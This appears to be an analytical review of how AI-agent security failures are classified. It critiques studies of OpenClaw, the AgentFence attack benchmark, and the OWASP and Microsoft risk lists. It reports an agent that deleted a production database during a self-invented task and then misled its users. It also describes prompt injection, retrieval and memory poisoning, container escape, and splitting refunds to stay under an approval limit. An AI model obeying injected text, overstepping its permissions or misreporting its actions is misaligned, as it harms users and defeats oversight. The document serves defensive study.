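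Aydin suggests that source interference got worse because models were instructed to verify claims but could check them only against a false context. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible. A model told to verify claims has good reason to mention them, if only to reject them. If the scoring didn't separate repeating a claim from endorsing it, some of the responses counted as harmful were cases where the defence worked. Attention hijacking has a similar scoring problem, since Aydin defines it by changed recommendations but measures it by emotional words.

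Whether the instruction helped at all against authority hallucination also depends on whether declining to cite anything counts as a success. The median model had an η of 0.58 in the original paper. The CIA+TA paper draws on the same experiments but gives a median of 0.00, probably because it excludes replies that contain no citation.

The 12,180 trials also repeat just 22 topics, scenarios and prompts, so the evidence is narrower than the total makes it look. Context poisoning has only one topic. Running a prompt 30 times shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but not whether it would respond the same way to a different one. Aydin also tested only one wording of each defence. All seven measures score the model's text, and the experiments didn't cover retrieval, so they provide little direct evidence about agents.

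The CIA+TA paper converts the results into risk scores. It multiplies the success rate of attacks by their impact and by a measure of how much models differ, then rescales the products so that the lowest of the seven categories gets 0 and the highest gets 10. Aydin set impact to 1 for every category, so the scores don't reflect how much damage an attack does. Identity confusion gets a 0 even though the median attack success rate was 21.7%. The risk that remains after a defence is the score multiplied by (1 − η), so identity confusion would keep its 0 even if the defence failed completely. The scores can rank the seven categories, but they don't measure absolute levels of risk.

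### Five kinds of fault in the runtime

Zhang and colleagues audited OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. It can run commands, read files, use stored passwords and send messages. The audit covers OpenClaw's runtime, the ordinary code around the model that builds prompts, interprets the model's output, starts tools, writes to memory and checks permissions.

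They derived their categories by applying STRIDE at three boundaries: where user input enters, where the program hands work to tools, and where it contacts outside services. At each one, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses the boundary, what privileged operation it can reach, and which component should have checked the data. They left out repudiation and most denial of service, which is hard to see without running the program. They split tampering in two because code that makes text safe for a prompt doesn't make a command safe to run.

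| Category | Untrusted input | Privileged operation | What the missing check should establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt handling | Text from users, documents, tools or memory | Entering the prompt or stored memory | The text is safe to place among trusted instructions |
| 2. Tool and skill execution | A value chosen by the model or a user | Running a command or loading an add-on | The value is safe to execute |
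| 3. Permission and isolation | A file path or sandbox setting | Using the computer's files and other resources | The action stays within its limits |
| 4. Network and communication | A web address, log line or error message | Sending a request or writing a log | The content is safe to send out |
| 5. Authentication and authorisation | The identity of a caller | Starting a privileged function | The caller has the right to use it |

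To classify a fault, an analyst goes through the categories in order and stops at the first whose missing check matches. This guarantees a single label, partly because earlier categories take priority over later ones. Reports of real faults, however, often describe more than one weakness. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports 521 weaknesses in 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, or about 1.5 per report.

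OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026. Zhang and colleagues couldn't recover the fix for 130 of them, and another 26 had no code that their tools could scan, which left 446. The most common weaknesses were familiar: 77 authorisation bypasses, 31 cases of path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) and 30 command injections. These mistakes can be more serious in an agent, because the program already has access to the user's files and passwords. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces whole families of advisories to single design errors, such as identifying a sender by a field that the sender can change.

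The team then wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, based on 229 of the advisories, and tested them on 217 later ones. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. But the scanned snapshots contained only the files that the fix had changed, and any warning in those files counted as a detection, even if it was about something unrelated. Rules that produce many warnings will therefore do well on this test.

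The results on OpenClaw's full codebase support this concern. Each scanner produced more than 3,000 warnings, and when a reviewer checked 25 from each, only 6 of the 50 were correct. All six came from narrowly written rules. The scanners also did badly at detecting incomplete lists of forbidden items, because a list with a missing entry looks like correct code unless the auditor knows what it should contain.

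Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to fit other agents that run on a user's computer but haven't tested this. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) has since assembled code from 67 agent projects for a different kind of static analysis, so a broader test looks feasible.

### Trials and code as evidence

An auditor can prove a code fault by pointing to the place where untrusted input reaches a privileged operation without a check. Anyone with the source code can confirm it without running a model. A reasoning fault, such as when a model treats a false claim as true, can't be traced to a line of code, so the evidence for it is the rate at which attacks succeed. That rate depends on the model, the wording of the attack, the attacker's persistence and the definition of success.

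*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) offers stronger behavioural evidence than Aydin's trials because it tested agents that could act. In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. OpenClaw's own documentation, *Prompt injection*, reports success rates from this competition of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone could be higher. Even a 0.5% rate is a problem if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 attempts at that rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

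Source code can show that hostile text can reach the model, but not how often the model will follow it. Public records don't show this either. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied 295 advisories and found that risks such as prompt injection consistently appear as conventional code weaknesses, with no explicit sign of whether a model was involved. An analyst who counts advisories will therefore probably find many execution faults and few reasoning faults, whatever the true proportions are.

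Akhond and colleagues provide some evidence that people may agree more easily on how to classify code faults. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.875 on Reddit posts and 0.905 on GitHub issues, but their decisions included whether a report belonged in the study, and a report could have several labels. Neither Aydin nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether two people would assign the same fault to the same category.

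### Repairs on each side

Developers can often eliminate a code fault completely and state which version contains the fix. They can usually only make reasoning faults less frequent, through a more resistant model, further training or better instructions. Aydin's results suggest that instructions need testing on each model before anyone relies on them.

However, a reasoning fault can be addressed in the runtime code. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, because models can confuse data with instructions. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, for example by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing. While handling the supplier's page, the refund assistant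 would then have only a supplier's rights, which don't include issuing refunds.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It uses tool descriptions to make the model that reads them less likely to send input that triggers a fault in the tool's code. This could help a company that depends on someone else's faulty server, but the fault remains, and the protection depends on how reliably the model responds to the description.

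### When untrusted text enters the prompt

A fault that lets untrusted text into the prompt can fit both schemes. OpenClaw used to copy the name of its working folder into the model's standing instructions. According to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), an attacker who got the program to run in a folder whose name contained line breaks or invisible formatting characters could break the structure of the prompt and add instructions. The advisory rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a prompt-handling fault. In Aydin's scheme, the model's response would probably count as source interference if the folder name contained a false claim, or as identity confusion if it gave the model a new role.

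The developers fixed the code fault described in the advisory by stripping control characters and line separators. This protects the structure of the prompt, but it doesn't fix the weakness in the model's reasoning. A folder name containing an instruction in ordinary words would pass through unchanged, and a model might still follow it.

Another case had a fault in the code, but tests found no reasoning fault. *Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reported that OpenClaw copied parts of incoming connection requests into its logs without cleaning them, which let an outsider insert almost 15 KB of text. The developers patched this fault. OpenClaw can read its own logs when troubleshooting, so the inserted text could end up in the model's context. When Kerkhofs tried this, the agent identified the text as an injection attempt and refused to act on it, though it would take many more attempts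 to estimate how often a reasoning fault occurs.

Log poisoning is also hard to place even within the runtime scheme. Zhang and colleagues put a similar fault under network and communication, because the fix belongs in the code that writes the log, but in their scanner rules they list log poisoning under prompt handling.

One clearer way to separate the two is to call a fault operational if the software gave the text too much authority before the model read it, and cognitive if the software labeled the text correctly but the model obeyed it anyway. GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes an operational fault, which it labels a trust boundary violation. OpenClaw could turn output from less trusted background tasks into trusted system messages, which is a fault even if the model ignores the messages. The folder name is operational for the same reason.

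By this test, the supplier's false refund page could be an operational or a cognitive fault. It is operational if the search tool presents the page as company policy, and cognitive if the tool names the supplier as the author and the assistant still applies the one-year window.

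## AgentFence: fourteen attack classes tested on eight agent designs

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on both reasoning and execution in one experiment, whereas Aydin measured only reasoning faults and Zhang and colleagues measured only faults in code. The method, AgentFence, runs fourteen classes of attack, each aimed at a particular trust boundary, against eight agent designs built on the same language model. It counts how often an agent oversteps its goals or its authority. Readers can directly compare the resulting rates for attacks on reasoning and on execution, but several of the published figures contradict one another.

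### The fourteen classes

AgentFence assumes an attacker who can reach an agent only through its normal inputs: user messages, retrieved documents and web pages, tool outputs, shared memory, and messages from other agents. The attacker can't alter the model, the infrastructure or the private configuration, so a backdoored model from a supplier is out of scope. Tool descriptions aren't among the listed inputs.

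| Class | What the attack targets | Designs labelled exposed (of 8) | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Direct prompt injection | The user's message channel | 8 | Below 0.20 |
| A2. Indirect prompt injection | Content the agent reads while working | 4 | Below 0.20 |
| A3. State injection | The agent's stored state | 2 | Not given |
| A4. Tool-use hijack | The choice of tool and its arguments | 4 | Not given |
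| A5. Planning-layer manipulation | The plan | 2 | 0.44 |
| A6. Retrieval poisoning | Retrieved documents | 4 | 0.47 |
| A7. Web search result poisoning | Search results | 4 | Not given |
| A8. Multi-agent role confusion | Which agent holds which role | 5 | Not given |
| A9. Delegation attacks | Tasks one agent hands to another | 3 | 0.18 |
| A10. Code-execution abuse | The tool that runs code | 2 | 0.22 |
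| A11. Chain-of-thought leakage | The agent's private intermediate reasoning | 2 | Not given |
| A12. Objective hijacking | The goal | 2 | Not given |
| A13. Denial-of-wallet | The budget, which the attacker tries to drain | 3 | 0.62 |
| A14. Authorization confusion | Whose authority the agent acts on | 1 | 0.54 |

The paper names the classes and cites a source for each but defines almost none of them, so the second column is mostly inferred from their names. The two classes it does illustrate overlap. Retrieval poisoning puts hostile passages into otherwise relevant documents, and planning manipulation puts plan-altering constraints into untrusted evidence, which may well be the same documents. The first class is named for where the attack enters and the second for what it damages.

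The supplier's false refund page could therefore be A6 because the assistant retrieves it, A5 because it changes the plan, or A14 because a supplier ends up setting company policy. Chen and colleagues avoid this overlap by using their seven boundaries to trace an attack through a system, and they explicitly don't treat the boundaries as a list of attack types. AgentFence turns boundaries into such a list, but it also gives messages between agents their own classes (A8 and A9), while none of the seven boundaries is specific to these messages.

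### What counts as a break

Each run produces a log of messages, tool calls, memory reads and writes, plans, retries and permissions. A run counts as a security break if the log meets at least one of five conditions.

| Condition | What the log must show | Share of breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized tool invocation | A forbidden tool or mode, or spending over the budget | 24%, together with unsafe arguments |
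| Unsafe tool argument | A permitted tool with a forbidden input, such as a file path outside the sandbox | Included above |
| Wrong-principal action | Text from a party without authority treated as a higher-ranking instruction, or an action under the wrong identity | 27% |
| State or objective integrity violation | A forbidden instruction or policy change in memory, or an unauthorized change of goal | 31% |
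| Attack-linked task deviation | A wrong answer or wrong evidence that hostile content caused | 18% |

The last condition depends on a separate flag, the attack link, which is 1 only if the log contains evidence that untrusted content crossed a boundary and influenced the agent's protected state or decisions.

For example, suppose the agent has to find the country in which a town hall's architect was born. One article names the architect, and another gives the birthplace as Denmark. An attacker has added text to a relevant document, giving the birthplace as Norway and instructing the agent to prefer that document in all later research. The agent writes a plan and retrieves the document. Reading the hostile text violates no rule, but the agent then saves a note to memory that this document outranks other sources. The attack link is now 1, and the run ends with a state integrity violation,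 because the note is an instruction that none of the agent's principals gave.

If the passage had contained only the false birthplace, the agent might have answered "Norway" without storing an instruction. That would be an attack-linked task deviation, provided the log shows that the answer came from the planted passage. An agent that answered "Norway" because it confused two architects would have made an ordinary mistake, which AgentFence records separately as a capability failure.

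Because runs end at the first break, the shares in the table partly reflect the order of events. Agents plan and gather sources before they answer, so a corrupted plan or note can end a run before the agent can give a wrong answer. Several conditions can also hold at once, yet the shares add up to 100%, and the paper doesn't explain how it divided such cases. Puppala and colleagues stress that 82% of breaks were boundary or authority violations and not task mistakes, but their definition of a break excludes ordinary task mistakes.

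A bigger concern is that only task deviations have to be linked to an attack. An agent that overspends meets the first condition whether or not anyone attacked it, and an agent can overspend just by repeatedly retrying failed steps. The paper gives no break rates for runs without an attack, so some of the 0.62 break rate for denial-of-wallet may come from ordinary overspending. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, by running tasks with and without injected instructions.

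The attack link is hard to establish. AgentFence accepts a tool call that the agent justifies with poisoned evidence, but an agent can cite a passage that didn't affect what it did. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. In one of its harmless tests, an agent receives an untrusted request to write a short marker to a protected file. The agent's closing message can't prove that it wrote the marker, so the software looks for a recorded attempt and a recorded result with the same call identifier. It doesn't infer causation from the order of events or from shared wording, and it withholds a conclusion if required evidence is missing.

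They also found that two of the five agent platforms they studied did not supply their own call identifiers. If the eight AgentFence designs differ as much in what they log, a design that records its planning and memory in detail could show more breaks without being less secure.

In AgentFence, software labelled the clear violations and two reviewers independently labelled the ambiguous ones. On a 20% sample, the reviewers' kappa was 0.81, which is high for judgements about causes. But they were judging attack links, wrong-principal actions and task deviations. Nobody had to sort the attacks into the fourteen classes, because the experimenters knew which attack they had launched.

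### The experiment

Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, so that differences between agents would come from their design. The tasks were 91 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. Puppala and colleagues turned each question into a conversation in which the agent proposes a plan, identifies sources, answers, cites its evidence and then takes follow-up questions.

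AgentFence introduced the attacks gradually over several turns, without resetting the agent. The tests varied how explicit an attack was, how often it recurred and whether it aimed beyond the current task. Where possible, all eight designs had the same prompts, tool interfaces, search systems and budgets, and differed only in features that belong to the design, such as its retry policy. The paper lists eight existing benchmarks as sources of attack scenarios, but none of them covers delegation attacks, code-execution abuse or objective hijacking.

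| Design | Average break rate | Classes labelled exposed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0.51 | 7 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 | 6 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 | 3 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 | 6 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 | 10 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 | 9 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 | 3 |
| LangGraph | 0.29 | 2 |

Attacks broke AutoGPT, which lets the model choose each next step, 76% more often than LangGraph, in which developers lay out the possible steps as a graph. Puppala and colleagues attribute high break rates to broad tool access, high retry limits and weak separation between the planner, memory and tools. This is plausible, though the eight designs differ in many ways at once.

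Neighbouring designs in the ranking differ by only 0.02 to 0.05, while the reported standard deviations are 0.04 to 0.08, so their order means little. It's also unclear what those deviations measure. A run either breaks or doesn't, so at a rate near one half the standard deviation across single runs would be about 0.5. The reported deviations are much smaller, so they must describe groups of runs, but the paper doesn't define the groups.

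The break rate does not measure damage. An overspent budget and a leaked password each count as one break, so denial-of-wallet can have the highest rate without being the most harmful class. ATFAA gives resource attacks its lowest grade for impact.

### Four "operational" classes

Puppala and colleagues describe the four classes with the highest rates (denial-of-wallet, authorization confusion, retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation) as operational. If an operational vulnerability is a weakness in how decisions become actions, only denial-of-wallet clearly qualifies, and even that attack can work by making a model reason needlessly. Retrieval poisoning corrupts the information an agent relies on, and planning manipulation corrupts its plan. Authorization confusion could be a fault in either execution or reasoning, since the software may fail to track who may give instructions, or the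 model may disregard a correct record.

The paper contrasts operational failures with textual ones, such as a chatbot producing forbidden text in a single reply. Agents fail over many steps and with real consequences, and the paper's examples of operational failure include poisoned beliefs that spread from one step to the next. By this definition, almost any failure in a working agent is operational. The paper classes the two kinds of prompt injection separately as "prompt-centric", but indirect prompt injection can arrive in the same document as retrieval poisoning and have the same consequences.

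About half of all breaks concern what the agent believed or intended, so "operational" does not mean execution here. Corrupted memory, plans and goals make up 31% of breaks, and attack-linked wrong answers another 18%. Forbidden tool use accounts for only 24%. The remaining 27% are wrong-principal actions, which are close to the confused deputy problem and don't clearly count as either reasoning or execution faults.

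### Looser settings and less memory

One of the paper's experiments separates the attack classes roughly into cognitive and operational groups. Puppala and colleagues relaxed the agents' settings one at a time, for example by allowing more tools, more retries or a weaker sandbox. Denial-of-wallet rose from 0.58 to 0.81, code-execution abuse from 0.22 to 0.49 and delegation attacks from 0.18 to 0.46. Retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation each changed by less than 0.10. They conclude that limits on budgets, retries and tool scope can contain cost, code and delegation attacks, but that attacks on beliefs and plans exploit a deeper problem of trust.

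The result makes sense for the refund assistant. Raising the payment limit doesn't make the supplier's false page more convincing, though it increases how much the company can lose if the assistant believes it. But the paper's example settings all govern execution. If the experimenters had loosened the rules on which documents a search may return, retrieval poisoning might have risen sharply while denial-of-wallet stayed the same. The test shows that these classes respond to different controls, but not that one kind is harder to fix.

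A second experiment supports this reading. Puppala and colleagues switched off memory writes, retries and delegation in turn on two designs, which they don't name. Without memory writes, breaks from retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation fell by up to 35%, so the right setting can make attacks on belief less successful. At least some of this fall may come from how AgentFence counts breaks, since an agent that can't write to memory can't break the rule against storing forbidden instructions, even if it still believes the planted text. Most of the breaks remained, presumably because a poisoned document can mislead an agent within a single conversation. Switching off retries significantly lowered denial-of-wallet, though the paper gives no figure, and it reports no result for delegation.

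The attack class is therefore somewhat useful to a defender. Spending caps and narrow tool permissions are good first defenses against cost and code attacks, and controlling what enters memory helps against poisoned documents. But neither experiment has a published result for authorization confusion, the class with the second-highest rate.

Puppala and colleagues nevertheless consider authorization confusion an upstream cause of other failures, because it correlates with objective hijacking (0.63) and tool-use hijacking (0.58). They don't explain what they correlated. If they used the rates of the eight designs, neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires about 0.71 for eight cases. A correlation also wouldn't show which failure came first.

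### Labels and rates that don't match

In the two tables above, a design counts as exposed to a class if attacks cause breaks in at least 30% of runs under standard settings, estimated from 30 or more runs. A cross means that the design lacks the interface the attack needs. A dash means that breaks happen only under looser settings, that the rate is above zero but below 30%, or that the attack needs an optional component that is off by default.

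The paper labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection. That label means a rate of at least 0.30, so the average must also be at least 0.30, but the paper reports an average below 0.20. This row has no dashes that would explain the difference.

Authorization confusion has the opposite problem. Only CrewAI is labeled exposed, and the other seven designs have dashes. The reported average rate is 0.54, but if each of those seven had a rate below 0.30, the average would be at most 0.39, even with a rate of 1.00 for CrewAI.

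A design without the necessary component would have no rate under standard settings, so the third meaning of the dash could explain this if the researchers left such designs out of the average. But they would have to leave out at least six of the seven, so the average across designs would cover only CrewAI and at most one other. Authorization confusion also doesn't seem to need an optional component, since every agent in the study takes in text from both its user and outside sources. Denial-of-wallet has a milder version of the same problem. Its labels allow an average of at most 0.56, but the paper gives 0.62 in its main results and 0.58 as the baseline for the permissive test.

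The design averages also conflict with the labels. BabyAGI has three exposed classes and eleven dashes, so its average must be below 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.45. Even to come close, BabyAGI would have to break in nearly every run for the three exposed classes, including direct prompt injection, and in just under 30% of runs for the other eleven. Deep-Researcher has ten exposed classes but a lower average than BabyAGI.

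Many of the labels most likely reflect judgments about each design's features rather than the 30% rule applied to measured rates. The exposure table's caption also suggests this, because it says a cross means that a design largely mitigates an attack, whereas the rule reserves crosses for impossible attacks. Deep-Researcher, for example, has a cross for objective hijacking even though attackers can manipulate its plan.

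But the labels can't be the only problem. The eight design averages have a mean of about 0.41. If every pairing of class and design counts equally, the six classes with no published rate would need to average about 0.47 to produce that mean. That is higher than the 0.44 rate for planning manipulation, which the paper ranks fourth of the fourteen classes.

Two smaller claims also fail. The paper calls the 0.23 rise in denial-of-wallet under looser settings the largest, but code-execution abuse rose by 0.27 and delegation attacks by 0.28. It also cites the stable ranking of designs at exposure thresholds between 20% and 40% as evidence that the averages don't depend on the threshold. The threshold only converts rates into labels, so changing it couldn't affect the averages.

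Puppala and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on February 7, 2026, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a version in its symposium proceedings on June 23. The AAAI version has the same results and contradictions, plus one new error. The caption that described the break types in the preprint now repeats the caption of another chart. In both versions, Puppala and colleagues promise to release the agents' configurations, the attacks and the labelling rules "upon acceptance". Those materials, together with the counts for each pairing, would settle most of these questions. Thirty runs for each of the 107 pairings without a cross would come to at least 3,210 runs, but the paper doesn't give a total.

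Until then, the broad contrasts are safer to use than the exact rates. The gap between AutoGPT and LangGraph is large, and looser settings affect cost attacks very differently from poisoned-document attacks. The exposure labels are a poor basis for deciding which attacks a team can skip in its own tests.

### One older model and one kind of task

Testing designs with the model held fixed can show differences between them, but not how much design matters compared with the model. Two studies that varied both found larger differences between models. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 384 poisoned code repositories. Changing only the model moved attack success by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing only the surrounding software moved it by at most 9.1. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found attack success rates from 40% to 75% across five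 models on OpenClaw, but only from 40% to 48.6% across three frameworks running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results don't refute the 22-point gap between AutoGPT and LangGraph, because AgentFence covers a much wider range of designs. Yang and colleagues compared current coding products, and two of the three frameworks in *ClawSafety* are OpenClaw and a sandboxed version of it. Drastic design changes can have a large effect. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that attackers compromised a single-agent setup in 24% of 800 trials and a seven-agent setup in 86%. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) found that agents refused 52.3% of attacks on the AutoGen framework and 30.8% on CrewAI, although this is a difference of only 14 refusals in 130 total tests.

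Rankings can also change from one kind of attack to another. On OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to hostile instructions in its skill files, but on a framework called Nanobot it was most vulnerable to email. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared models instead of designs and found that 44.9% of pairs changed order when the same hostile content arrived by a different route. So LangGraph's low average across the fourteen attack classes doesn't show that it's the safest choice against any particular one.

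Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is now an old model, and attack success rates vary widely between models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues included it among 19 models whose rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Puppala and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a second model and report that the main patterns held, but they don't name it or give its results. AgentFence's rates for prompt injection also aren't comparable with the 0.5% to 8.5% from the public competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, each attempt had to succeed in a single turn, while AgentFence applied pressure over a whole conversation.

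Some of the designs are also old. OpenDevin, a coding agent that began in March 2024, is now called OpenHands (Neubig, 2025, *One Year of OpenHands*). The original BabyAGI dates from March 2023, and its developer has since archived it, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. AgentFence doesn't specify which versions it tested.

The tasks are probably the narrowest part of the experiment. Answering a HotpotQA question requires reading and reasoning, but not making payments, changing code or accessing another person's account, so an agent that tries any of these is easy to recognize as broken. In real work the same actions are often part of the job, which makes them harder to refuse and to label. Wei and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often in tasks about running computer infrastructure, where urgent incidents and a legitimate need to share system details made hostile requests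 look normal. They succeeded least often in legal work, where agents were more careful with privileged information.

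## The OWASP and Microsoft lists used by security teams

A company that runs agents can't easily repeat an experiment like AgentFence, so its security team often starts from a published list of risks. OWASP and Microsoft publish two of the best-known lists. Both rely heavily on practitioners' experience, and neither sorts risks by a single principle. An entry may be named after how an attack gets in, the part of the agent it corrupts or the damage it causes. This matters little when a team uses the list as a checklist, but it causes problems when someone counts incidents by entry.

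### How OWASP compiled its Top 10

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list builds on OWASP's longer catalogue of agent threats, which ATFAA also drew on. OWASP updated the catalogue at the same time so that the two would match. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, who contributed over more than a year. A review board with members from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the project's leaders, also mentions a public consultation that included Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

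In the launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the risks are not theoretical, and they name a known case for six of the ten entries. The cases differ in kind, and include a demonstration involving AutoGPT by the security firm Positive Security and an accident involving the coding platform Replit. The post names no case for the entries on identity, communication between agents, cascading failures and human trust.

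Neither the launch post nor the press release explains how OWASP decided the order of ASI01 to ASI10. Expert judgement is the most likely basis, because ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM applications relied on practitioners' judgement in every edition before 2026. A team therefore has little reason to fix ASI03 before ASI06 just because its number is lower.

### Ten entries of four kinds

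Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which a member of the review board wrote, quotes most of OWASP's definitions. The second column below summarises them. The last two columns use the definitions to classify each entry by kind and as cognitive or operational, which OWASP doesn't do itself.

| Entry | What it covers | Kind | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01. Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's objectives, tasks or decisions | Cause | Cognitive |
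| ASI02. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Capability | Mixed |
| ASI03. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains or passes on authority that it should not have | Capability | Trust boundary |
| ASI04. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, model or prompt is malicious or altered | Route | Trust boundary |
| ASI05. Unexpected code execution | An attacker gets the agent to write or run harmful code | Capability | Operational |
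| ASI06. Memory and context poisoning | Planted content distorts the agent's later reasoning | Cause | Cognitive |
| ASI07. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Route | Trust boundary |
| ASI08. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through several agents and grows | Outcome | Mixed |
| ASI09. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies too much on what the agent tells them | Route | Trust boundary |
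| ASI10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended function and does harm | Outcome | Mixed |

ASI01 and ASI06 are cognitive because their definitions concern the agent's goals and what it takes as true. Harmful actions usually follow, but the fault exists before any tool runs. ASI06 covers document stores and the current context as well as long-term memory, so it includes the supplier's false refund page even if the assistant doesn't save it.

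The launch post calls ASI01 "Agent Goal Hijack", but the press release calls it "Agent Behavior Hijacking". A changed goal is clearly cognitive, but an attacker can change an agent's behaviour without changing its goal, for example by tampering with a tool.

ASI05 is operational because the main weakness is that generated text runs as code without enough checking or isolation. In the AutoGPT case, the agent followed instructions on a web page to download and run a script, which then escaped from its container (a closed-off environment for running programs) because of configuration errors. The attack began by deceiving the model, but a properly isolated container would have limited the damage.

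ASI02 is harder to place because it involves both a reasoning fault and an execution fault. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts commands such as "clean old items", and an attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old. The agent deletes them and emails the data out. The attack works only if the agent misjudges the records' age and the tool deletes them without checking it.

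Under OWASP's list, an agent that misuses a tool within its authorised privileges falls under ASI02, while one that gains or inherits authority falls under ASI03. The 5,000-dollar kettle refund is therefore ASI02 if the payment tool allows that sum. Under ATFAA, the classification depends on intended permissions, which are much harder to establish after the fact. But OWASP's test only separates ASI02 from ASI03, so if the supplier's page prompted the payment, ASI01 and ASI06 also fit.

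Four entries concern trust boundaries. Under ASI03, a developer's assistant might leak a powerful access token to a less privileged agent, and an attacker then uses the token to make a private code repository public. Under ASI07, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it their instructions. ASI09 could count as cognitive because it involves a mistaken belief, but an employee holds that belief, not the agent. OWASP gives trust boundaries considerably more space than ATFAA, which lists no supply-chain threat.

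ASI08 and ASI10 describe outcomes, which can have almost any cause. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI* quotes OWASP as defining ASI08 by "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". In one example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network. The false alarm may come from an attacker or from the model's error. The Replit case, under ASI10, involved no attacker. A coding agent deleted the company's production database while carrying out a maintenance task it had made up, and then gave misleading answers about it. Counts of incidents under these two entries therefore include both attacks and accidents.

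### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's taxonomy makes that distinction explicitly. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the first version in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* describes the method as a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and work out the consequences. The team applied this method to current agents and to designs it expected to see later, so much of the first version was prediction.

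The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society and can occur without an attacker. It also divides each group into novel failures, which occur only in agentic systems, and existing ones, which agents make more likely or more serious. The novel security failures include adding a malicious agent to a group of agents and manipulating the order in which agents act. The existing ones include memory poisoning, indirect prompt injection (which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection) and bypassing human approval. Neither division depends on whether the fault lies in reasoning or execution.

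The June 2026 revision added seven failure modes. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons for adding them. Open-source agents had spread quickly, and an audit of OpenClaw shortly after its launch found 512 vulnerabilities. MCP had become the standard way to connect tools and had accumulated flaws. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into everyday products. The red team had also spent a year attacking deployed agents.

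| Failure mode added | What happens | Why Microsoft added it | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code | Agents now load tool definitions in plain language from outside registries | ASI04 |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to be part of the task redirect the agent's goal | The first version did not clearly separate how an agent is compromised from what the attacker wants | ASI01 |
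| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check | Agents increasingly delegate tasks to one another | ASI03, ASI07 |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Text or images on the screen contain instructions that people don't notice | The first version had no category for these agents | None of its own |
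| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a session biases later steps | Red teamers found it highly effective and hard to detect | ASI06 |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | A tool description or server overrides the agent's instructions or other servers | The first version came before these protocols were standard | ASI02, ASI04 |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, standing instructions or approval rules | Many of the red team's most damaging attacks relied on such details | None of its own |

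Session context contamination and capability disclosure have the clearest support from the red team's findings. Most of the others reflect changes in how people build agents, and goal hijacking fills a gap in the original scheme.

The additions are as varied as OWASP's entries. If a third party's tool description redirects an agent's goal, the attack fits supply chain compromise, plug-in abuse and goal hijacking. Capability disclosure may do no direct harm, but it can help an attacker with later attacks. For instance, someone who learns that the refund assistant asks for human approval above 100 dollars can submit several claims for 99 dollars each.

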